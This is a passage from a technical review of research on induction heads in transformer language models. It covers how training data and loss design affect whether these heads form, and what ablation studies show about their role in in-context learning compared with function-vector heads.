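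- At 100%, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer read the joined pairs.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly, because different heads specialised in different circuits at the same time. The circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve for a large model is therefore weak evidence that its circuits formed gradually.

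### Whether abruptness is evidence of function

Muşat and colleagues' theory supports the idea that, in their task, induction heads exist because models need to copy. By following the gradient, it shows that each part of the circuit grows because it improves the copied answer. The suddenness of the phase change adds little evidence. With linear attention, the previous-token pattern grows gradually, but it still grows because it lowers the loss, as with softmax. The circuits in Minegishi and colleagues' task form suddenly even though copying cannot solve it.

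Later in training, some heads in Pythia dropped out of the induction circuit and others joined, but the ability to do induction remained. This would be expected if training preserves induction regardless of which heads perform it. Singh and colleagues' experiments fit the same view, because in-context learning faded when the models had another way of lowering the loss.

None of this establishes that induction heads form in real language models to meet a need for copying from context. A circuit that formed for some other use of matching and copying would have the same interdependent parts and could appear just as suddenly.

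## Whether repetition in the training data produces induction heads

The most direct test of whether the need to copy produces induction heads is to change how much copying helps prediction and train again. Several research groups have done this.

### How much repetition the heads need

Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens whose next token is the same as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A again and F follows E again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the last F has no next token, so the reliability is 0.5. Frequency measures how often the induction rule makes a prediction, and reliability measures how often the prediction is right.

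The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and forced the second half of each 64-token sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations and fitted a boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that did not:

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

Here *P<sub>A</sub>* is the frequency and *P<sub>B</sub>* is the reliability at which the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5. The reliability has to be about 0.37 if one token in ten is a repeat, and about 0.89 if one in a hundred is.

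Reliability matters more than frequency in forming induction heads. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case. In the second, the induction rule is wrong nine times out of ten. This suggests that the heads depend on whether copying predicts the next token correctly, and that many repeated pairs alone are not enough.

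Natural text has a threshold too. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages so that only 30% contained any repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

Their last experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple account based on need. It used artificial text, some of which lacked local dependency, meaning that the current token didn't influence the next one except through the repeats the researchers imposed. No head learned prefix matching on this text, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9 and copying would have been very useful. The researchers suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if the next token doesn't depend on the current one. However, some of these models showed partly induction-like behaviour on other measures, so they may have learned to copy in a way that the prefix-matching score misses.

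Other properties of the text mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed on just one kind of artificial text. It combined a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, with local dependency and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

The idea that such properties matter goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). They gave a transformer eight handwritten characters with labels, then a ninth character to label. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight labelled characters belonged to the same class as the ninth. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the context.

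When more of the training sequences were bursty, the model became better at learning new characters from the context and worse at recalling memorised labels. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The model did well at both when the classes followed a Zipfian distribution about as skewed as that of words in many languages. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never learned to use the context. These results are consistent with the later ones, since burstiness raises frequency and reliability together. However, accuracy on new characters doesn't show whether induction heads were responsible.

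### Training without a reward for copying

Changing the text changes more than the value of copying. Şahin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing which predictions count towards the loss. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves out every position *j* in the set

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

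A token does not count toward the training loss if it has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. When "Mrs Dursley" appears a second time, the model still receives "Dursley" as input, but its prediction of that token does not count. If "Mrs Potter" then appears for the first time, the prediction of "Potter" does count.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. Wherever a prediction still counts towards the loss, the correct token has never followed the current one in that context, so the induction rule is always wrong. The results therefore show the effect of penalising copying, which may differ from the effect of only removing the reward.

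Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, along with an ordinary model for comparison. Both used Pythia's data and settings. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens, so almost a third of ordinary text completes a pair that already occurred in the context. This puts the text above the boundary that Aoyama and colleagues found, whatever the split between frequency and reliability, although they fitted the boundary on much shorter contexts.

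By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also had far fewer heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8:

| Training run | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 12 of 128 heads | 1 |
| Second starting point | 8 | 1 |
| Third starting point | 9 | 2 |

The two extra runs used different hardware and numerical precision and were slightly shorter, so they are not exact repeats. They still make it unlikely that the result depends on one particular set of starting weights.

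Training on fewer tokens could have caused the drop by itself, so the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions in each context. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The drop therefore depended on which positions were ignored. The control stopped at 5,000 steps, which was long enough for the ordinary model to learn to copy. HAPAX was further behind the ordinary model at that point than at the end of training, so some copying seems to have come back later.

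The phase change disappeared as well. In the HAPAX model, the one strong matching head developed gradually over 1,800 steps. In the extra runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, while in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and then became negative. When the researchers computed the measure using only tokens that the induction rule could not predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump in the usual measure therefore comes mainly from tokens that the model can copy.

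### Blocking the heads while copying still pays

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly while still rewarding the model for copying. None of these attempts stopped the copying.

Researchers first added a penalty for prefix-matching attention on random sequences. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text. When they applied the penalty to the training text instead, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still repeat random sequences. Its heads now attended one position away from the usual target, where the necessary information was also available.

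The researchers also reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. Under this treatment, a model with 160 million parameters developed three times as many prefix-matching heads as an ordinary model. When they also reset the optimiser's record of recent updates to those heads, training stalled, and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

These failures support the selected-effect claim. The heads kept re-forming during training as long as copying helped, but few strong ones formed once it stopped helping. However, the need to copy explains the ability better than it explains the exact attention pattern, since the model learned another pattern when the usual one became a disadvantage.

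### What remained without the reward

HAPAX did not remove prefix matching entirely. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. This makes sense because HAPAX penalises copying, so a head that finds which token came next last time can help the model by ruling that token out. Copy-suppression heads do the same in ordinary models. At least some of the remaining prefix matching may therefore be useful rather than a leftover.

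Some of it may also come from the model's initial random weights. A later head can use information about the previous token that exists for another reason, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues tested this by taking the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head in the ordinary model and feeding it into the same model before training. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

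The three untrained heads that scored highest after this change later ranked among the top five in the trained ordinary model. Two of the top three matching heads in the HAPAX model, which had the same starting weights, also responded. Some heads have a slight tendency to match before training, so a reward for copying could not have produced it. This tendency is the clearest by-product in these experiments and may help determine which heads become induction heads, but a score of 0.122 is far below 0.8.

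### Abstractive tasks without copying

Training might also preserve induction heads because they help with tasks that require more than copying. Şahin and colleagues examined this by testing both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. They used a standard version of the tasks and a version that excluded the correct answer from the examples.

| Type of task | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
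|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models were about equally accurate in the standard version, but HAPAX was clearly more accurate when the prompt excluded the answer. Of the significant differences on individual tasks, 13 of 22 favoured HAPAX in the standard version, and 26 of 28 did when the answer was excluded. The ordinary model was especially bad at classifying passages when the answer was not in the prompt, so much of its apparent skill at classification came from repeating labels.

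HAPAX's lead when the correct answer is excluded from the prompt's examples probably overstates its ability. Its training discourages it from repeating what followed the same token before, and every answer in these examples is wrong for the new question. In a sentiment task with two possible labels, the only label left must be correct. A 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 86.7% on this task with the answer excluded but only 28.8% on the standard version, which suggests that the higher score is not due only to skill at judging sentiment.

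The translation and word tasks are a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes the scores. HAPAX did better on both groups. The larger HAPAX model did too, scoring 13.3% on translation and 41.8% on word forms and meanings, against 9.6% and 36.1% for the ordinary model of its size. Across all 34 tasks in the standard version, it scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about harder kinds of in-context learning.

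HAPAX weakened extractive learning, as one would expect. On a task where the model must pick the first of five words, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 17.1%.

Abstractive ability developed at about the same time with and without the reward for copying. In the extra runs, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until about step 3,000, then rose. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had peaked earlier, at step 1,600. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX and still mattered for abstractive tasks.

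If training kept induction heads mainly because they help with abstractive tasks, many should have remained under HAPAX, which still rewards correct predictions that need more than copying. The heads largely disappeared, while the abstractive ability remained. They could still provide a smaller benefit on abstractive tasks, outweighed by the penalty on copying, but that benefit does not seem to produce them.

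A stricter version of HAPAX also treated tokens with similar embeddings as matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This excluded 52.5% of the training tokens and cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 89%. Accuracy on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% on the standard version of the tasks and 12.8% with the answer excluded. The model still got 29.1% of country capitals right, about the same as the ordinary model. The overall drop is hard to interpret because the stricter rule also removed much that has nothing to do with exact copying.

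### Increasing the reward

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each training token more weight would affect each of the 16 attention heads in a trained two-layer model with 3 million parameters. One pattern in these estimates separated tokens that complete a repeated sequence from other tokens. Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which the tokens most strongly associated with induction counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models at each setting.

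Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of zero. They formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores with a weight of two or four. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. Previous-token heads responded similarly, so in models this small they may exist mostly to supply induction heads.

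The circuit therefore gets stronger as the weight on these tokens increases. However, Wang and Murfet chose the tokens by their estimated effect on the heads and did not check whether the model could copy them. The pattern they used also contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, and setting the weight to zero changed how the heads responded to word parts and numbers. HAPAX is better evidence that copying is the reason, because its rule picks out exactly the tokens that a model can predict by repeating an earlier pair.

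Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by adding text that rewards copying. Each added snippet was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They compared these models with same-sized models trained on only natural text with the same amount of computation.

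The effect depended on model size. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the strongest induction heads were two or three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text. A mixture of forward and backward snippets also produced slightly more heads with positive induction scores (five against three in the smaller model and eight against seven in the larger). At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had earlier and stronger induction heads, and 12 heads with positive scores, compared with six in the model trained on forward snippets. This result doesn't support Sabry and Belz's description of the increase as reliable. They measured the heads only at the end of training, so the results don't show whether any formed sooner.

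One likely reason for the weak effect is that copying already helps predict natural text often. Once the training data has enough repetition for induction heads to form, adding more may make little difference.

The extra snippets did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy either. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model with snippets averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for the natural-text model. On 19 simpler tasks, such as changing capitals or choosing a word from a list, the natural-text model was clearly better at that size. Natural-text models also predicted natural text better at every size, perhaps partly because the snippets left less computation for training on natural text.

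Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction head from every layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the simpler tasks. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random heads.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Forward snippets: induction heads removed | Forward snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
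| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text models lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text concentrates induction in a few important heads, while the snippets encourage redundant ones. This is plausible, but they removed one head from each layer whether or not it did any induction. In the largest models, 12 of the 30 removed heads had positive scores in the natural-text model, but only six did in the model with forward snippets. The natural-text model's bigger drop could partly reflect the removal of more real induction heads. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also suggests that the results are very noisy.

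Some models received snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, so that A B C D E was followed by E D C B A. Heads that copy backwards barely developed, and the highest score for this behaviour was about 0.04. Rewarding a behaviour therefore does not guarantee that a head specialised for it will form. The models may have copied backwards in another way, for example by attending to the earlier copy of the current token and reading what a previous-token head had written there. Alternatively, transformers may learn forward copying much more easily, in which case induction heads are common both because they are needed and because they form easily.

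### When another solution forms first

A model may learn a different solution even when counting what followed earlier matches would help. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states each. A model can predict the next state by counting pairs within the sequence, as statistical induction heads do, or by memorising all the chains, recognising which one produced the sequence, and recalling its probabilities.

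The memorising circuit also begins by attending to the previous state, but its second attention layer averages over the whole sequence instead of attending to matches. An MLP then uses this average to select which chain to recall. When the researchers transferred the average from one sequence to another, the model predicted the second sequence as if it came from the first sequence's chain.

The solution depended on how many chains there were:

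| Number of chains in training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model memorises the chains and forms no induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head forms, but memorising eventually replaces it |
| More than about 7,000 | The induction head remains |

The upper threshold is an estimate, because the time before memorisation takes over becomes very long as the number of chains grows.

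Counting pairs works equally well for any number of chains, so its usefulness cannot explain these thresholds. But the chains become harder to memorise as their number grows. Chan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they increased the number of image classes.

At the lower threshold, the result depends on which of two circuits forms first, the induction head or the one that memorises the chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with about 94 chains, and each either formed an induction head fairly early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Slowing only the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. Slowing the attention learning changed neither the data nor the architecture, so how fast a circuit forms can determine whether it forms at all.

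Gibson and colleagues also examined what first pushes a simplified transformer without MLPs towards an induction head. As in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, the model first relies on single-symbol counts. Two small statistical biases then start to move it towards induction. One is that a random chain with ten states returns to its state from two steps earlier about 10.8% of the time instead of 10%, so attending to the previous state helps slightly even without induction.

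The other bias affects matching and works much like the faint signal in Muşat and colleagues' task. If B often follows A, the states before a B include slightly more As than usual, so even a first layer that averages over all of them gives the second layer a weak signal of A to match. Both biases are weak, but they push the model toward an induction head.

To test the first bias, the researchers removed it by randomly replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence. Attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, but the induction head still formed. A previous-token head can thus begin to form for reasons other than induction, through a path that the finished circuit no longer uses. Once both parts of the circuit exist, they continue to develop because they are useful for counting pairs.

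### How much the need to copy explains

In language models of up to about a billion parameters, induction heads are present mostly because copying is useful. The main evidence is that few strong heads formed when copying was no longer useful, even though the text and architecture were the same. In addition, when researchers interfered with the heads but kept copying useful, training restored the heads or produced another way to copy. Together, these results satisfy Wright's test much better than ablation could, because they address why the heads form as well as what they do in a finished model.

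The need to copy does not guarantee that induction heads will form. The text must also lead the model to use its current token, and the model must not learn another solution too well first. Ordinary language seems to meet both conditions easily, because it repeats constantly, neighbouring words depend on each other, and there are far too many possible continuations to memorise. This would explain why induction heads are so common in transformers, though not inevitable.

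The need to copy also leaves some details of the circuit unexplained. The starting weights give some heads a small advantage, and previous-token heads can arise partly for other reasons. But whether these parts combine into a strong matching and copying circuit depends on the reward for copying.

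## What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

The need to copy explains much of why induction heads form, but not what they do once they exist. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads, or circuits much like them, produce most in-context learning. Researchers have tested this causal claim with ablations, and the results depend heavily on what they measure afterwards.

### The original thesis and its evidence

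Exact copying is too narrow to produce most in-context learning, so the thesis relies on a looser version of the induction rule. If A* was followed by B* earlier in the context and the current token A resembles A*, the head predicts a token B that resembles B*. Exact copying is the special case where the two pairs are identical. Olsson and colleagues compare the looser rule to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts that the same thing will happen again.

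They graded their evidence separately for three groups of models:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence graded as causal comes mainly from ablations. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from their small models, at checkpoints throughout training, and measured how the token-loss difference changed. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, each on 10,000 examples. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For two-layer models, the only rival explanation they found was plain copying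 heads, which copy without matching, but one-layer models also have those heads and gain much less from context.

Models with MLPs are harder to interpret because an MLP can build on a head's output, and removing the head also disables what the MLP does with that output. The results were also less uniform. In a four-layer model, no heads stood out as clearly as in the other models. In a six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect from removing the others.

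Olsson and colleagues did not run a full set of ablations on their large models, because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, compared with 200 for each small one. With so few checkpoints, it is less surprising that two changes seem to happen together.

The alternative they found most compelling is that the phase change happens when a model learns to combine heads in general. An induction head needs an earlier head's output, but so would many other circuits, and large models have more heads available to form them. If all of these circuits formed in the same window, the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and the timing would look the same.

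### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran ablations on two much larger models, Meta's Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They mean-ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, first the top 1% and then the top 3%, or about 10 and 31 heads in Llama. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

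Their main tasks used meaningless labels. In one, the model saw sequences such as "X H X H", labelled "Foo" because two letters alternate, and random sequences such as "Z E W F", labelled "Bar". It then had to label a new sequence. In another task, the "Foo" examples were pairs of words such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, both models were right about half the time. With ten examples, Llama's accuracy was as follows:

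| Pattern to recognise | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (A B A B) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated last letter (A B B B) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Mirrored letters (A B C B A) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Pairs of word types | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

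The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, on the alternating letters. InternLM2 was less sensitive, and its largest drop was 18.2 points.

Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples helped, compared with none, on ordinary language tasks. When the model had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, removing the top heads made ten examples slightly worse than none. Hate-speech detection was the only task where removing Llama's induction heads did not clearly do more harm than removing random heads.

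In a further experiment, they left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. At the colon before the missing label, for example, the heads could no longer attend to the labels that came after earlier colons. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's score on the alternating letters by 26.0 points, more than half as much as removing the heads had. This is good evidence that the heads help by attending to the earlier labels. But the same block would disable any head that collects labels from the examples, whether or not it follows the induction rule.

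These are large effects for so few heads. But in all of these tasks, the correct answer is one of a few labels, and the examples normally include every label. The results are therefore evidence that induction heads help with extractive tasks, but they don't show whether the heads also help with abstractive ones.

### Function-vector heads

Another kind of attention head, the function-vector head, seems better suited to abstractive tasks. Todd and colleagues (2024) and Hendel and colleagues (2023) found that a model given examples of a task forms a compact vector that encodes the task. Function-vector heads produce this vector, and adding it to the model's activations makes the model perform the task even without useful examples.

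Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored every head in three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt reads "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:" and no longer shows the task.
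3. Insert the average output into the head on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In symbols, the score of head *h* on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer *y* is

$$S_{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $\bar h$ is the head's average output for the task. If "Cairo" has a probability of 5% on the shuffled prompt and 12% with the average inserted, the score is 0.07. A head that only copies tokens should score low, because the average over many prompts contains little about any particular token to copy.

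Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

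This correlation complicates ablation. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 10% by induction score is about 100 heads, which may well include many of the 20 strongest function-vector heads. Ablating those 100 heads would then remove function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by skipping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They call this ablation with exclusion.

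Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

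The comparison excludes heads that score highly on both measures, so it ignores any help those heads might give with few-shot tasks by doing induction. But the exclusion also took the highest-scoring overlapping heads out of the function-vector group, and removing the remaining function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from both induction heads and function-vector heads. This probably explains only part of Crosbie and Shutova's results. They removed at most 3% of heads, and most function-vector heads rank too low on induction to be among those removed, at least in the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The difference in tasks may matter as much. The HAPAX models, which had few strong induction heads, were also much worse at extractive tasks but not at abstractive ones.

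### From induction heads to function-vector heads

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and then continued to improve gradually.

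Many heads that ended training as function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, then fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction, but they looked at only eight checkpoints per model and could have missed brief changes.

There are two proposed explanations for why some heads shift from induction to the function-vector mechanism during training. Induction may help the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the order in which the two appear, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because they perform several functions. The ablations are evidence against this, because removing function-vector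 heads without high induction scores still greatly impairs in-context learning.

Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX models, so a strong induction head may be a convenient stepping stone to them, but it does not seem to be a necessary one.

Function-vector heads form well after the phase change, so they are not the other circuits that, under Olsson and colleagues' preferred alternative, might have formed during it. They are an example of how the mechanisms of in-context learning can change later in training.

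### How the measure decides the result

Yin and Steinhardt found the reverse pattern when they measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models.

A little algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose that removing some heads raises the loss by *c*<sub>50</sub> at the 50th token and by *c*<sub>500</sub> at the 500th. The token-loss difference becomes

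$$\Delta' = (L_{50} + c_{50}) - (L_{500} + c_{500}) = \Delta + c_{50} - c_{500}$$

If removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.10 nats at both the 50th and 500th tokens, the measure doesn't change. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.02 nats at the 50th token and 0.06 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.04 nats. Induction heads would then look more important, although removing them did less damage at both positions.

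Kapl and colleagues measured the cost position by position and found a similar pattern. They compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- An ordinary model with 36 separate layers.
- A depth-grown model, which started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four until it had 36. Each copy then trained independently.
- A looped model, which runs one block of eight layers twice and so gets 36 steps of computation from 28 layers.

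Researchers removed 9% of the heads in each model, with exclusion, and measured the loss over a context of 4,096 tokens. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss substantially early in the context, and the increase then levelled off. Removing induction heads raised the loss only slightly at first, but the increase kept growing with position. In the depth-grown and looped models, it eventually exceeded the increase from removing function-vector heads. It never did in the ordinary model, where function-vector heads remained more important even late in the text.

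Kapl and colleagues found that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three models. But when they removed larger shares of the induction heads, the depth-grown and looped models lost more performance than the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how it gets its layers, even when the training text is identical.

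The token-loss difference also misses what happens early in a prompt. A prompt with ten short word pairs may be only about 50 tokens long, so it can end where the measure begins. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. That advantage lowers the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, so it largely cancels out. This helps explain why the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one.

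Olsson and colleagues were open about choosing the loss-based measure over few-shot accuracy, but they assumed the two would generally correlate. Much of the later dispute comes from treating claims about one measure as claims about the other.

Studies using the same measure still disagree about small models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had found clear effects in small models, but they removed heads one at a time and usually held all attention patterns fixed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt removed whole groups. These differences in method may explain some of the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

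### Redundancy

A model can also lose an important head without much effect if other heads do the same job. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and tested the models on an artificial copying task. Each of these heads had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87. For comparison, Saldaña Ulloa also removed 24 random heads from each model, one at a time.

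In OPT-125M, a Meta model, the effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for random heads. It was 4.3 standard deviations above in Pythia 160M and 2.1 in Pythia 410M. In the GPT-2 models it was weak or not significant, despite their high scores.

Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, removing the MLP lowered the copying score by 2.16, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41. An MLP is much larger than a head and processes every token, so this doesn't mean that the MLP copies. The head's contribution looks more specific. In Pythia 160M, removing the head left the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings intact.

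Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives stronger evidence of redundancy. Wang used the weights to estimate how well each head could read what each earlier head writes, and grouped heads that were closely connected. In the GPT-2 models, most or all of the five strongest induction heads fell into one group. Wang then removed different parts of this group and tested how well the model could still predict the second copy of a random sequence. The table gives the share of this copying ability that each removal destroyed:

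| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group | Equally many heads from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (30 heads in group) | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium (47) | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large (184) | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |

A value above 100% means that the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.

Removing only the five strongest heads from GPT-2 medium or large barely affects copying, although the rest of the group clearly supports copying. Wang interprets these remaining heads as redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss. Some of them may instead provide input that the induction heads need, because the group in GPT-2 small also contains the main previous-token head. Removing that head would disable the induction heads even if there were no backup. In GPT-2 small, the losses from removing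 the five heads and from removing the rest add up to more than 100%, as one would expect if the two parts depended on each other.

Copying itself also seems to be spread across nearly all heads in a model, according to evidence from Bansal and colleagues (2023) cited in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). Crosbie and Shutova report that Bansal and colleagues could remove up to 70% of the attention heads from OPT-66B, a much larger model, with little loss on a range of tasks.

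Redundancy might also explain part of why induction heads seem unimportant for few-shot learning, but probably not all of it. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, or about 200 in their larger models, which should include most of the possible substitutes. Kapl and colleagues removed 9% by the same method, which was enough to make late tokens noticeably harder to predict. But exclusion always spares the strongest function-vector heads, which often retain some tendency to do induction, so a few substitutes may remain.

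### Removing too much, or the wrong thing

Ablations can also overstate a component's role. Wang deleted two directions from the residual stream at every layer, which removed 82–96% of copying ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. Uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so these Pythia models could hardly predict anything. Their failure to copy is therefore weak evidence that the two directions have a special role in induction.

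*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a more basic mistake, which is ablating a head at the wrong point in the computation. In GPT-2, the outputs of the heads in a layer sit side by side until an output matrix mixes them. Setting one head's portion to zero before this step removes that head, but zeroing the same portion afterwards removes a little of every head in the layer. The paper compares the two methods for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and treats only the first as valid.

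It then repeats the valid procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and finds five heads that matter for a copying task. Three of them are in the first layer, where a head cannot follow the induction rule, but they may supply information that later heads need. A head can therefore be important for copying without being an induction head, which is a reason to identify heads by their behaviour before removing them.

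### The functions that the evidence supports

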